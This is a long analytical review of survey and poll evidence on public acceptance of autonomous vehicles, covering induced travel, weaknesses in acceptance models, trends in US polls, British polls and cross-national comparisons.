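Some people expect that they would travel more if they had an autonomous vehicle (AV). ASU News' *Forecasting the future of mobility* describes a survey, reported in 2020, of about 3,500 residents of the Phoenix, Atlanta, Tampa and Austin metropolitan areas. In the Phoenix sample, 25% said they would make more trips with an AV. Nearly 40% said they would travel more at peak hours, because they could do other things on the way and tolerate congestion more easily.

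These percentages are shares of people, so traffic could grow by a much smaller percentage. If everyone now makes the same number of trips and a quarter of them start making 20% more, the total rises by 5%. That increase could still matter on a road that is already full at rush hour.

Lehtonen, Malin and colleagues (2022), in *Why would people want to travel more with automated cars?*, analysed questionnaires from 359 people who rode in a Level 3 car during the L3Pilot road tests. After the ride, 81% said they would use the system on their everyday trips, 39% said they would choose destinations further away and 25% said they would make more trips.

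Participants who rated the system as more useful were more willing to use it on current trips and to travel more. Wanting to do leisure activities on the way predicted extra travel even more strongly, while wanting to work was not among the main predictors. A campaign that persuades drivers that the technology is useful might therefore also encourage them to drive more.

Some of this extra travel would benefit the people making it. Participants whose decisions to drive depended on darkness or fatigue were more willing to make additional or longer trips, as were those who said they would travel more if it were easier. These participants could make visits they now have to forgo. Lehtonen and colleagues suggest that shared vehicles, automated public transport or electric bikes could meet some of the same needs with less traffic.

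*Rebound effects undermine carbon footprint reduction potential of autonomous electric vehicles* (Onat, Mandouri and colleagues, 2023) used a web survey of 330 adults in Qatar to study the extra travel that easier driving might cause. This rebound effect averaged 29% in households with three or four adults, 22% in those with one or two and 20% in larger ones. The researchers combined it with estimates of the energy and materials the cars would need. They calculated that if the electricity came from natural gas, automation would cut driving emissions by 17% but raise manufacturing emissions by 40%, partly because heavier use would wear out batteries and other parts sooner. Total lifetime emissions would rise by about 8%.

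The survey provides weak support for such precise figures because the sample is small and, as Onat and colleagues caution, few respondents had any experience of AVs. The sample also looks unusual because 86% of those aged 46 or over were willing to adopt AVs, a higher share than in younger groups, whereas most earlier studies found older people less willing.

Surveys can't establish how automated vehicles would affect congestion, because that also depends on how the vehicles drive. Connected Automated Driving's *Steering or floating towards automated mobility?* says road capacity will depend partly on how automated vehicles follow the car ahead and interact with other road users. It warns that a large increase in distance travelled might cancel any gains in safety and efficiency. Respondents also can't anticipate how they would react to each other's travel choices. Someone who plans to travel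 more at rush hour might change their mind once thousands of others had done the same.

### Problems with the acceptance models

Respondents rated usefulness and intention on the same scale and in the same block of statements. One usefulness statement is that the car "would be useful in my daily life," and one intention statement is "I would use a conditionally automated car during my everyday trips." Anyone who agrees with the first is likely to agree with the second, whether or not they would buy such a car. Saravanos's measure of social influence also includes willingness to recommend the car to others, though this reflects the respondent's own opinion of it.

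General enthusiasm for new technology can inflate the correlation between usefulness and intention scores. Suppose it accounts for 40% of the variation in each score, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other. The scores would still have a correlation of 0.40, even though no specific belief about usefulness had affected intention.

In the L3Pilot data, answers about usefulness and intention to use overlap heavily. Saravanos estimated how closely the two sets of statements would correlate if each measured its subject without error, and the result was 0.966. A value of 1 means that the sets are indistinguishable, and researchers often treat anything above 0.90 as a warning. Saravanos acknowledges that the answers may partly reflect a broad liking for automated cars. If so, the fact that the model explains 83% of the variation doesn't show that researchers understand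 why people would use one.

The chain of beliefs also did not improve prediction over a plain linear model. When Saravanos tested the model on answers held back from the estimation, its average error score was 0.676, compared with 0.649 for the linear model and 1.148 for guessing the average answer.

The models also don't show that usefulness causes acceptance. The European and 17-country models treat enjoyment as a cause of perceived usefulness, while the 2021 model treats perceived usefulness as a cause of enjoyment. The coefficient was strong and positive in all three, as one would expect if the two beliefs are correlated and the data can't be used to determine which came first. People may also decide first that they want the car and then find reasons why it would be useful.

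Fairness and ethics are missing from all three models. The L3Pilot questionnaire asked whether respondents would let the car collect data, but the European and 17-country models do not include the answers. Saravanos cites research by Arpaci and colleagues that identified cost, security and privacy concerns as barriers. Such concerns may matter even when a model explains 83% of the variation. A driver who dislikes being monitored may rate the car as less useful for that reason, and the effect of this ethical concern would then appear in the model as an effect of usefulness.

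### Evidence from meta-analyses and field trials

Saravanos cites meta-analyses from 2021 and 2022 which found that usefulness regularly predicted acceptance, as did trust, perceived risk, enjoyment, social influence and ease of use. The strength of these links varied with region, culture, level of automation and other conditions. Because the link with usefulness recurs across many studies, it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. However, if most of those studies measured beliefs and intentions in one sitting, combining them would not remove the resulting inflation of the link.

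Field trials address the separate objection that survey respondents are judging a car they have never seen. In a 2018 experiment by Xu and colleagues, participants rode in a Level 3 car on a test track. According to Nordhoff and colleagues' European paper, usefulness was the strongest predictor of willingness to ride again. Saravanos reports that ease of use became more important once people had experienced the car. Ease of use may therefore have had low coefficients in the online surveys because respondents had never had to take back control.

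Participants in the L3Pilot road tests also answered some of the questions at different times, describing their unmet travel needs before the ride and their willingness to travel more after it. Lehtonen and colleagues still found a link between the two. However, they measured usefulness and willingness together after the ride, so the criticism still applies to the link between those measures.

Many of the participants worked for the companies testing the cars or were recruited through those companies' contacts. This may help explain why 81% would use the system on everyday trips, compared with 53% in the European online survey. Lehtonen and colleagues think employees may have been reluctant to criticise the system. If nearly everyone rated it highly, the ratings would vary little between participants, and the study could have underestimated the importance of usefulness.

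A stronger test of causation would randomly assign people to cars that differed in usefulness, for instance in how often the driver had to take over, and then record how much each person used the car. Stated intentions also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the European survey, 60% of drivers predicted they would use a Level 3 car if they had access to one, but only 28% planned to buy one. Studies of people who already ride in robotaxis can at least compare attitudes with actual trips.

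## National polls on driverless vehicles over time

Pollsters usually ask simpler questions than researchers who test acceptance models. They ask whether people would be willing to ride in a driverless car, or would feel comfortable or afraid doing so, and some repeat the same question every year with a new sample. Few of the repeated questions are about time savings or fairness. In recent US polls, between an eighth and a quarter of respondents answered favourably about riding, and trust has not grown since 2017 in the longest series.

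### The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey

The second wave of the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, from February and March 2026, had 8,567 adult respondents. Batur and Pendyala report how comfortable respondents said they would feel in four situations, based on their experience or, if they had none, their expectations. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable," with "neither" in the middle.

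| Situation | Somewhat or very comfortable |
|---|---|
| Riding alone in an AV | 24.7% |
| Driving alongside an AV | 24.5% |
| Walking or cycling near an AV | 22.0% |
| Sharing an AV ride with strangers | 16.1% |

Batur and Pendyala attribute the low figure for shared rides to discomfort with strangers rather than with the technology. This is plausible, since the vehicle is the same whether people ride alone or share. But respondents did not rate a shared taxi with a human driver, so the survey can't show whether people mind strangers more when no driver is there to step in.

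Respondents also rated six statements about AVs and AI. Batur and Pendyala found that 74% wanted to be able to take control of an AV manually if something went wrong, and the same share wanted communities to have a say in the use of AI in transport. Slightly more than half doubted that AVs would be widely available soon. About one in five trusted AI-powered transportation to be more reliable, and about as many supported public investment in infrastructure for AVs.

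A habit of agreeing with every statement can't explain a gap of more than 50 points between statements in the same set. The wish for manual control is hard to reconcile with robotaxis, because a passenger in the back seat can't take the wheel. The statement about communities covers all AI in transportation, but respondents saw it alongside statements about AVs, so their answers to it are weak evidence of what they think about AI in traffic signals or fares.

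### The American Automobile Association series

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, has surveyed US drivers about self-driving vehicles every year since 2016, according to AAA Idaho. The survey measures how many would be afraid to ride in one, how many would trust it and how many are unsure.

About three-quarters of U.S. drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles in 2016, and Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars* reports no change in 2017. Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) adds that 19% would trust the vehicle and 4% were unsure. Korosec's *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (2018) reports that the share who were afraid fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% in the results AAA released in January 2018. By May 2018, it had risen to 73%, according to Insurance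 Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018).

The share of people afraid of self-driving cars rose again, from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. AAA's director of automotive research, quoted in Automotive Fleet, had not expected such a sharp loss of trust. The share fell to 66% in 2024, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024), and to 61% in January 2025.

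The latest fall, from 2024 to 2025, may be due to chance. Kelley Blue Book reports that the 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, although F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) puts the sample at more than 1,000. If the 2024 survey was about as precise, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 6 points. The 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 is too large to dismiss as chance.

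The table shows the years for which all three shares are available. The full split for 2025 comes from InsideEVs, and the 2022 "unsure" figure is the other two shares subtracted from 100%. The last column excludes unsure respondents and shows how many of the rest were afraid.

| Survey | Afraid | Unsure | Trust | Afraid, excluding the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 4% | 19% | 80% |
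| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% | 78% |
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 79% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

Between 2017 and 2025, the share of people who were afraid of driverless vehicles fell by 17 points and the share who trusted them fell by 6, while the share who were unsure grew. Among people who gave a definite answer, about four in five were afraid in every year shown except 2024, when the share was higher.

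A change in method may account for much of the increase in "unsure" answers. AAA interviewed people by telephone in 2018, while the 2025 respondents came from a standing panel. People often choose "unsure" more readily when it appears on a screen than when they must volunteer it to an interviewer. Comparisons between years from 2022 to 2025 are therefore more reliable than comparisons between 2017 and 2025.

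### What crashes can explain

AAA telephoned 1,014 adults in the first week of April 2018, according to a copy of a news report on techyes. In March, an Uber test vehicle had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver assistance system, had crashed in California, killing its driver. The share of respondents expressing fear had risen since the previous survey, from 73% to 83% among women and from 52% to 63% among men.

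The crashes probably frightened some people, given their timing, but they can't explain why fear had fallen by 15 points in the previous survey. If chance or a difference in method made that result unusually low, part of the later rise was a return to normal.

The rise in 2023 is harder to link to an event. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* quotes a 2024 AAA statement about "several well-publicized incidents." In one of the best known, in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. But fear had already risen by then, and it was 2 points lower in the next survey. Wider unease about AI may also have contributed, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022.

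A yearly poll can't isolate the effect of a crash, because many other things happen in the same twelve months. To do that, pollsters would have to interview random samples every week and compare the answers from just before and just after the crash. They would also need to ask who had heard about the crash, because news coverage can't directly influence people who never saw it.

### The AAA Foundation's trend study

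The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, AAA's research charity, runs a separate, more detailed survey each July and August. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a probability-based panel, with between 1,804 and 2,218 respondents a year. Respondents watched a video about the levels of automation before answering, and the analysis includes only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it.

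The polls asked drivers which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. Between 20% and 26% chose Level 2, at which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. That share rose significantly over time, while no other level's share showed a significant trend. Drivers also became more likely to trust Level 2 to prevent crashes and less worried about it on every item in the questionnaire, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

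In 2025, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 car would malfunction, compared with 47% for a Level 2 car. Data privacy, the most clearly ethical concern listed, worried 61% at Level 5 and 40% at Level 2.

Familiarity may have improved attitudes toward Level 2 automation, since most newer cars now have the necessary features. AAA's 2019 survey, as reported by Insurance Journal (2019), found that drivers who used assistance technology were 68% more likely to trust semi-autonomous cars. However, people who already trusted such features may have been more likely to buy a car that had them.

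The panel also included 316 drivers who answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. The Foundation describes a shift among them toward Levels 2 and 3. Of those who first chose Level 0, 49% later chose a higher level, and 57% of those who first chose Level 5 later chose a lower one. Some movement toward the middle is inevitable when people answer inconsistently, because an answer at either end of the scale can only change in that direction.

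The published percentages imply that 111 of these drivers moved to a lower level, 74 moved to a higher one and 131 did not change. If their views had been stable and they had only answered inconsistently, about as many should have moved up as down, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. These drivers therefore seem to have become more cautious, but the Foundation warns that they may not represent the population.

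Respondents also rated their comfort with Level 5 technology in several kinds of transport. The share who were at least somewhat comfortable was highest for subways and trains, where it rose over the period, but it fell for robotaxis, buses, rental cars and privately owned cars. The rise for trains suggests that growing unease about AI in general was not the only cause of these declines. People may see driverless trains as a different technology because trains run on fixed tracks, and many airport shuttles and some metro lines have run without drivers for decades.

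The Foundation suggests that news coverage of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes may have shaped opinion. This would fit the difference between trains and robotaxis, but the survey did not measure what news respondents had seen. The Foundation tested for steady trends across the whole period, which can miss a sudden rise or fall in one year, so its results are compatible with AAA's finding that fear jumped in 2023 and eased slightly afterwards.

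A third repeated survey shows almost no change in confidence. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports an index of comfort and purchase intent of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 in 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of vehicle owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, evidently without a matching rise in confidence.

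### Why the percentages differ

Recent US polls give quite different impressions of the public, partly because respondents choose from different sets of answers.

| Poll | Respondents | Answers offered | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, January 2025 | 888 | Afraid, unsure or trust | 13% trust | 61% afraid |
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 | Degrees of comfort without a neutral answer, plus "not sure" | 23% at least somewhat comfortable | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
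| Transportation Heartbeat, February and March 2026 | 8,567 | Five-point comfort scale with a neutral answer | 25% somewhat or very comfortable | Not published as a total |

The AAA and Pew surveys offered different answer choices, so their results don't show that public support nearly doubled between January 2025 and early 2026. "Trust" is a stronger word than "somewhat comfortable," and AAA offers no mild positive answer. Bishop reports that 43% of Pew respondents would be "not at all" comfortable, which leaves 28% who would be "not too" comfortable. Some of that 28% might have told AAA that they were unsure.

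The Pew and Transportation Heartbeat figures may match closely partly by chance. On Pew's scale, people with mixed feelings must lean one way or the other unless they say they are not sure, while the Transportation Heartbeat survey lets them choose "neither." All else being equal, this should make Pew's comfortable share higher. But the Transportation Heartbeat sample may include more people who like new technology, which would raise its comfortable share and narrow the gap.

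The AAA Foundation asks people how comfortable they are with Level 5 transport and gives them three options: comfortable, somewhat comfortable and not comfortable at all. Someone who is mildly uneasy has no option that fits exactly and may choose "somewhat comfortable." The trend is still informative because the options stayed the same, but the level of comfort can't be compared with Pew's.

In AAA's 2025 survey, 61% said they were afraid of riding in a self-driving vehicle, but AAA Idaho reports that 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. If both figures cover all respondents, some people who were afraid did not rule out riding in one.

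Answers also depend on the type of trip, which respondents have to imagine if the question doesn't specify one. JD Power found that 54% of vehicle owners had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% did for transporting children. Comfort with goods travelling in driverless commercial vehicles scored 46 out of 100, the highest of any item, but only 16% of owners were comfortable sharing the road with a driverless semi-truck.

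The AAA Foundation's analysis leaves out people who understand little about automation and those without a licence, such as blind people. It therefore misses some of the people who might benefit most from a driverless car, as does JD Power's sample of vehicle owners.

### Polls in Britain

YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults on 29 January how willing they would be "to be a passenger in a fully driverless car" if such cars were allowed on British roads. The published results are 7%, 16%, 25%, 43% and 9%. If these run in the usual order, from very willing to very unwilling and then "don't know," 23% were willing and 68% unwilling. This split is close to Pew's in the United States, although willingness is not the same as comfort.

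An earlier poll came closer to testing whether efficiency would change people's minds. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults to choose between two taxis of equal cost and convenience. Of these, 85% chose the taxi with a human driver, 6% chose the driverless one and 6% had no preference. A driverless taxi would probably need to be cheaper or more convenient to attract most of these people, but YouGov did not ask how large a saving would be enough.

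In the same poll, 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi in any situation, while 22% would feel comfortable only in good weather and 12% in any weather. In total, 34% could be comfortable at least some of the time. Three months later, 23% appeared willing to ride, but the questions are too different for this to show a decline.

### Dissatisfaction with human drivers

Polls about fear of driverless cars rarely measure what people think of human driving. In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested whether people who see dangerous driving around them are more favourable to AI drivers. They used an August 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 US adults, 49% of whom thought people in their community were driving less safely than five years before.

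Respondents rated six local problems, including speeding, drunk driving and phone use, as major, minor or not a problem. Rafe and Das combined these ratings into a score for concern about local driving, and seven other answers into a score for general attitude to AI. The outcome was whether respondents thought AI would do better or worse than a human at driving someone from one place to another. The researchers coded the answers as 1 (worse), 2 (not sure), 3 (about the same) or 4 (better).

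Concern about local driving was related to this rating in two opposite ways. Among people with the same general attitude to AI, each extra unit of concern raised the predicted rating by 0.037. But more concerned people also had a less favourable attitude to AI (−0.075), and each unit of that attitude was worth 0.338 on the rating. The total is

0.037 + (−0.075 × 0.338) = 0.037 − 0.025 = 0.012,

which is not significantly different from zero. Complaints about bad drivers are therefore a poor guide to support for AI ones. General attitude to AI was a much better predictor.

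The two separate effects are fragile. Rafe and Das calculate that an unmeasured trait could eliminate the negative one by creating a correlation of only 0.02 between the unexplained parts of the two outcomes. General fearfulness might be such a trait. Concern about local driving also predicted a higher rating of AI at writing news stories, and this link was stronger than the one for driving. Bad local driving seems an unlikely reason to favor AI journalists, so the concern score may reflect something broader than experience on the road.

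The study's six questions are about how serious the problems are now, and its model leaves out the question about change over five years, so it does not measure the effect of deteriorating driving, despite its title. The outcome covers only how well people think AI drives. People who think it drives as well as a human may still object to its data collection or prefer to drive themselves.

### The public and transport professionals

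The Transportation Heartbeat results allow a rough comparison with the transport professionals whom Qian and colleagues surveyed in 2023. Of the professionals, 82% agreed that community engagement is important in developing AI, and 74% of the public thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. Most people in both groups favoured public involvement, but the 8-point difference doesn't show that professionals favour it more, because the questions were worded differently. "Community engagement" could mean a meeting at which planners explain a decision, while "a say" suggests some power to change it.

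The groups seem much further apart on expected benefit. Among the professionals, 77% agreed that AI can make transport more efficient and save costs, while about one in five members of the public trusted AI-powered transportation to be more reliable. Much of this gap could come from the wording of the questions, since a commuter might accept that AI can save a bus company money and still not trust it to get the bus there on time.

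Education may also explain some of the apparent divide between professionals and the public. Nearly three-quarters of the professionals had a postgraduate degree, and Batur and Pendyala found that members of the public with graduate degrees were more likely than others to trust AI in transport. They were also about three times as likely as people with a high school education or less to feel comfortable around AVs.

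## Surveys that compare countries

Separate national polls can't show whether Britons are warier of driverless cars than Americans, because pollsters word their questions differently. Cross-national surveys reduce this problem by asking people in many countries the same question. They find widespread unease and large gaps between national averages, although individuals within a country differ far more than the averages do. Researchers know much less about why the gaps exist. Some gaps may come from differences in how pollsters recruit respondents or how people use answer scales.

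### The International Social Survey Programme

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a group of research institutes that ask people in their own countries the same set of questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports the answers of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. On average, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, Americans were less comfortable than average, and Filipinos were the least comfortable.

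The US version, given on the General Social Survey's *aidrive* page, states that robots or AI can do various human actions and asks how respondents would personally feel about "being driven in a driverless car." They answer from 0 ("totally uncomfortable") to 10 ("totally comfortable"). Bautista and colleagues count 0 to 3 as uncomfortable, 4 to 6 as the middle and 7 to 10 as comfortable.

This grouping removes a lot of detail from the US answers. Of the 1,566 Americans who chose a number in 2024, 66% fall into the uncomfortable group, 22% into the middle and 12% into the comfortable group (unweighted). But 45% chose 0, so most of the uncomfortable group gave the lowest possible score. That 45% is close to the 43% in Pew's 2026 poll who would be "not at all" comfortable. If only 5 counted as the middle, the uncomfortable share would rise to 72% and the comfortable share to 17%.

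The 57% is an average across the 29 participating countries, and Bautista and colleagues caution that it does not estimate world opinion. Nineteen of the countries are European. China, Britain and all of Latin America are missing, and South Africa is the only African country. The broader 2021 World Risk Poll surveyed 125,000 people in 121 countries. BusinessLIVE (2022) reports that in every country polled, more people said they would feel unsafe in a self-driving car than said they would feel safe.

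The ISSP institutes also ran their surveys at different times, between late 2022 and early 2026, and opinion can change quickly. In AAA's poll of US drivers, fear rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023. Two countries with identical views could therefore get different results if one was surveyed in 2022 and the other in 2024.

The same module asked how worried people were that "machines, computer programmes, and Artificial Intelligence (AI)" would take over many human jobs within ten years. On average, about 60% were somewhat or very worried, ranging from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, with the US at 68%. The question covers the whole economy, so worried respondents may have been thinking of office work rather than taxi driving. Researchers could use the individual answers, available from the GESIS data service, to test whether people who worry about jobs are also less willing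 to ride.

### How much depends on the country

Bautista and colleagues estimate that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes on the three questions they analysed, which covered jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. This share, the intraclass correlation, can be small even when national averages differ noticeably.

The estimate comes from a logistic model, which works with the logarithm of the odds that a person is uncomfortable. Each country's log-odds can be higher or lower than average, and the variance of these departures is the between-country variance, σ². The model assumes that differences between individuals follow a standard logistic distribution, whose variance is π² ÷ 3, or 3.29. The intraclass correlation is then

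σ² ÷ (σ² + 3.29).

If the result is 6%, σ² must be 3.29 × 0.06 ÷ 0.94 = 0.21. The standard deviation between countries on the log-odds scale is the square root of 0.21, or 0.46.

The average of 57% uncomfortable corresponds to odds of 57 to 43, which have a logarithm of 0.28. A country one standard deviation below average has log-odds of 0.28 − 0.46 = −0.18, or about 46% uncomfortable, and a country one standard deviation above has log-odds of 0.74, or about 68%. If countries' log-odds follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of countries fall between these percentages and most of the rest fall between 35% and 77%.

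The difference between 46% and 68% of people being uncomfortable would matter a great deal to a company choosing where to launch a robotaxi service. But nationality is a poor guide to what any one person thinks, because even in a typical wary country about a third of people don't say they are uncomfortable. Country also explains only a small share of the variation in answers to the jobs question, despite a 39-point gap between Finland and the Philippines.

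The 5% to 7% also depends on how reliable the answers are. Someone who would choose 3 one day and 5 the next adds to the variation within a country even if they hold the same view as everyone else. If half of the variation within countries were such noise, removing it would raise the country share from 6% to about 11%. Differences in interview method and timing could inflate the country share, because they can make national averages differ even where opinions do not.

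### Britain in YouGov's eight-country study

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, compared Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Attitudes were generally negative, but Singapore was the exception. AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World In Detesting* (2026), which repeats part of an Auto Express article, reports that 43% of respondents in Singapore had a positive opinion. If both figures come from the same question, at most 27% of Britons were positive, at least 16 percentage points below Singapore.

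AutoSpies describes the 73% figure as discomfort with driverless cars being allowed on UK roads, but the summary of the original article, *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026), refers to riding in one. These attitudes can differ, since a person could refuse to ride but not object to others doing so, or could worry more as a cyclist than as a passenger. The figure is close to the 68% who appeared unwilling to be passengers when YouGov asked in January.

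British consumers were already nervous about driverless vehicles around 2021, when a YouGov comparison found that 62% of them felt this way, along with 58% of consumers in the United States and just over half in Australia and France.

Jervis reports that job losses are Britons' greatest fear. But in a June 2026 poll of 1,053 Londoners, the most common concerns about using autonomous passenger vehicles were how they would respond to unexpected situations (48%), road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%), according to the London Assembly. Job losses came sixth, at 25%, in slides from the Greater London Authority. Londoners may differ from other Britons, but the June question also asked about "using" the vehicles, which directs attention to the respondent's own ride rather than the driver who might lose work.

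The same poll shows how a list of concerns can understate an ethical one. Only 7% of Londoners chose privacy, yet only 17% trusted the companies a great deal or a fair amount to collect and analyse personal data. Respondents picked about two and a half concerns each on average, so people who were more worried about a crash may have left out privacy even if they object to the data collection.

Opposition was also less widespread than unease. In June, 42% of Londoners opposed the use of these vehicles in the city, 29% supported it and the rest took neither side. A separate study, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, found that most felt uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as cars with human drivers.

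### Cars, buses and trains

YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. This fits the AAA Foundation's finding that Americans are more comfortable with automated trains than with robotaxis. In a 2019 European Union survey, respondents were less comfortable with automated vehicles that had less human supervision.

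An older survey by the law firm Kennedys compared types of transport in six places. The table shows the share of respondents who were somewhat or very comfortable with each type, as published by London Loves Business.

| Place | Own driverless car | Driverless taxi | Driverless bus | Driverless train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 28% | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| China | 66% | 55% | 56% | 59% |
| Hong Kong | 19% | 15% | 15% | 32% |
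| Singapore | 35% | 29% | 32% | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 23% | 22% | 31% |
| United States | 28% | 25% | 24% | 28% |

Comparing answers to different questions within one place is more reliable than comparing answers to one question across places. If Singaporeans tend to answer favourably, their figures for both buses and trains will be higher, but the gap between the two will be largely unaffected. That gap is 26 points in Singapore, 17 in Hong Kong, 9 in the UK and 4 in the United States.

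Familiarity could explain much of this pattern. Singapore has run driverless metro lines since 2003, while most driverless trains in the United States are airport shuttles. China fits this explanation less well, because several of its cities have driverless metros but the gap there is only 3 points. Chinese respondents were so favourable to every type of vehicle that there was less room for a gap.

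### The Michigan and European surveys

Schoettle and Sivak (2014) surveyed 501 to 610 people online in each of six countries for *Public Opinion about Self-Driving Vehicles*. Their questionnaire is useful because it covers efficiency and privacy as well as fear. The table combines the two most favourable answers for each benefit and the two most worried answers for each concern. All rows except the first and last refer to completely self-driving vehicles.

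| Answer | China | India | Japan | US | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive general opinion | 87% | 84% | 43% | 56% | 52% | 62% |
| Shorter travel time likely | 78% | 74% | 42% | 46% | 39% | 45% |
| Less congestion likely | 72% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 47% | 48% |
| Concerned about riding | 49% | 79% | 52% | 67% | 57% | 57% |
| Concerned about data privacy | 85% | 82% | 63% | 69% | 62% | 60% |
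| Would not ride | 3% | 8% | 33% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Has a university degree | 71% | 93% | 48% | 44% | 41% | 49% |

Of eight possible benefits, people in Japan, the United States, the UK and Australia were least likely to expect shorter travel time and less congestion. They were more likely to expect fewer crashes or better fuel economy. In the later L3Pilot survey of European and other drivers, faster journeys were also the least expected of the listed benefits of Level 3 cars. High expectations of efficiency existed alongside ethical concern in China and India, where respondents were the most worried about privacy.

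More than half of UK respondents had a positive opinion of the technology in 2014, and 73% were uneasy in 2026. These results cannot safely be compared, because the first is about general opinion and the second is about riding in it or sharing the road with it. In the 2014 survey, only 14% of UK respondents had a negative opinion of the technology, but 57% were moderately or very concerned about riding in it.

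The European Union's 2019 survey had a much stronger design for comparing countries. Interviewers spoke face to face with 27,565 people in the 27 current member states and the UK, each in their mother tongue. Marques dos Santos, Duboz and colleagues (2022) report in *An acceptance divergence?* that most respondents were not comfortable with autonomous cars on the roads and only a minority would consider buying one.

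Marques dos Santos and colleagues also used software to classify 19,540 European news articles as positive, negative or neutral. Negative sentiment was common in the press, while policy documents were mostly optimistic about safety and efficiency. Wary citizens and a critical press may influence each other, or both may react to the same crashes. To show that coverage explains national differences, researchers would need evidence that opinion is worse where the press is more negative, and preferably that the coverage came first.

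### Educated city dwellers in online panels

Online surveys often find the greatest enthusiasm in poorer countries. In an earlier international study, YouGov found that 61% of respondents in Mexico and 58% in India looked forward to being able to buy an autonomous vehicle, compared with 17% in Britain and France, 18% in Germany and 19% in the United States. YouGov notes that its Mexican and Indian samples were urban and did not represent either country as a whole.

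The Michigan study has the same weakness. Schoettle and Sivak drew their Indian respondents from a pool of about 400,000 people and gave them the questionnaire in English. They acknowledge that their Chinese and Indian respondents were probably better educated and richer than the general population. Marques dos Santos and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people with more education and income tend to be more willing to use automated vehicles, so the samples probably made both countries look more favourable than they were.

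The error could be large. Suppose one in ten Indian adults has a degree, 84% of them are positive and 52% of everyone else is, the same as in the UK. The national figure would be

0.1 × 84% + 0.9 × 52% = 55%,

which is slightly below the US result. The survey can't show whether this is what Indians without degrees thought, since it reached hardly any of them.

The ISSP results add to the suspicion. The Philippines is one of the poorer countries in the module, and its people were the most worried on all three questions. If low income made people enthusiastic about new transport technology, they should have been among the least worried. High income doesn't explain the results either, because Americans were less comfortable than average while the Japanese and South Koreans were more comfortable.

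### Translation and answering habits

A word such as "comfortable" may suggest physical ease in one language and peace of mind in another. People in different countries also use scales differently, which may have affected the Michigan results. Japanese respondents were the least likely to call any of the eight benefits "very likely" and also the least likely to be "very concerned" about any of the eleven listed problems. They may have held weaker views or avoided strong answers. A third of them said they would not ride in a self-driving vehicle, the highest share in the study, so their mild answers didn't mean they were relaxed about the technology.

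The same habit could affect Japan's position in the ISSP survey. Bautista and colleagues rank countries by the share of answers from 0 to 3. If people in one country prefer the middle of the scale, fewer of them will give those answers, and the country will look less uncomfortable even if few people there would be happy to ride. Comparing the shares who answered from 7 to 10 would help separate real comfort from reluctance to give extreme answers.

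The robotic surgery question used the same scale, so it provides another check. Americans were more uncomfortable than average with driverless cars but close to average on having a robot operate on them. A general habit of choosing low numbers can't easily explain that difference, so Americans probably do object specifically to the cars. In the Philippines, Japan and South Korea, the answers on cars and surgery differed from the average in the same direction, which could reflect a general view of robots or a way of using the scale.

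Researchers could measure answering habits directly by also asking about a familiar situation, such as riding in a taxi with a human driver. If Filipinos also gave ordinary taxis low ratings, their discomfort with driverless cars would look less distinctive. Marques dos Santos and colleagues did not test whether their questions worked the same way across Europe, and they focused on opinion in the EU as a whole instead of ranking countries.

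### Exposure, attachment to driving and trust

Robotaxis operate in several US cities, while *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) describes a couple of dozen test vehicles in London that still had safety drivers in October. Britons might be warier because they have had less exposure to driverless cars. In YouGov's October 2025 poll, 85% of Britons preferred a taxi with a human driver, and 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis. In a similar YouGov poll of 1,002 Americans, 78% preferred a human driver, and 74% had little or no trust in driverless taxis.

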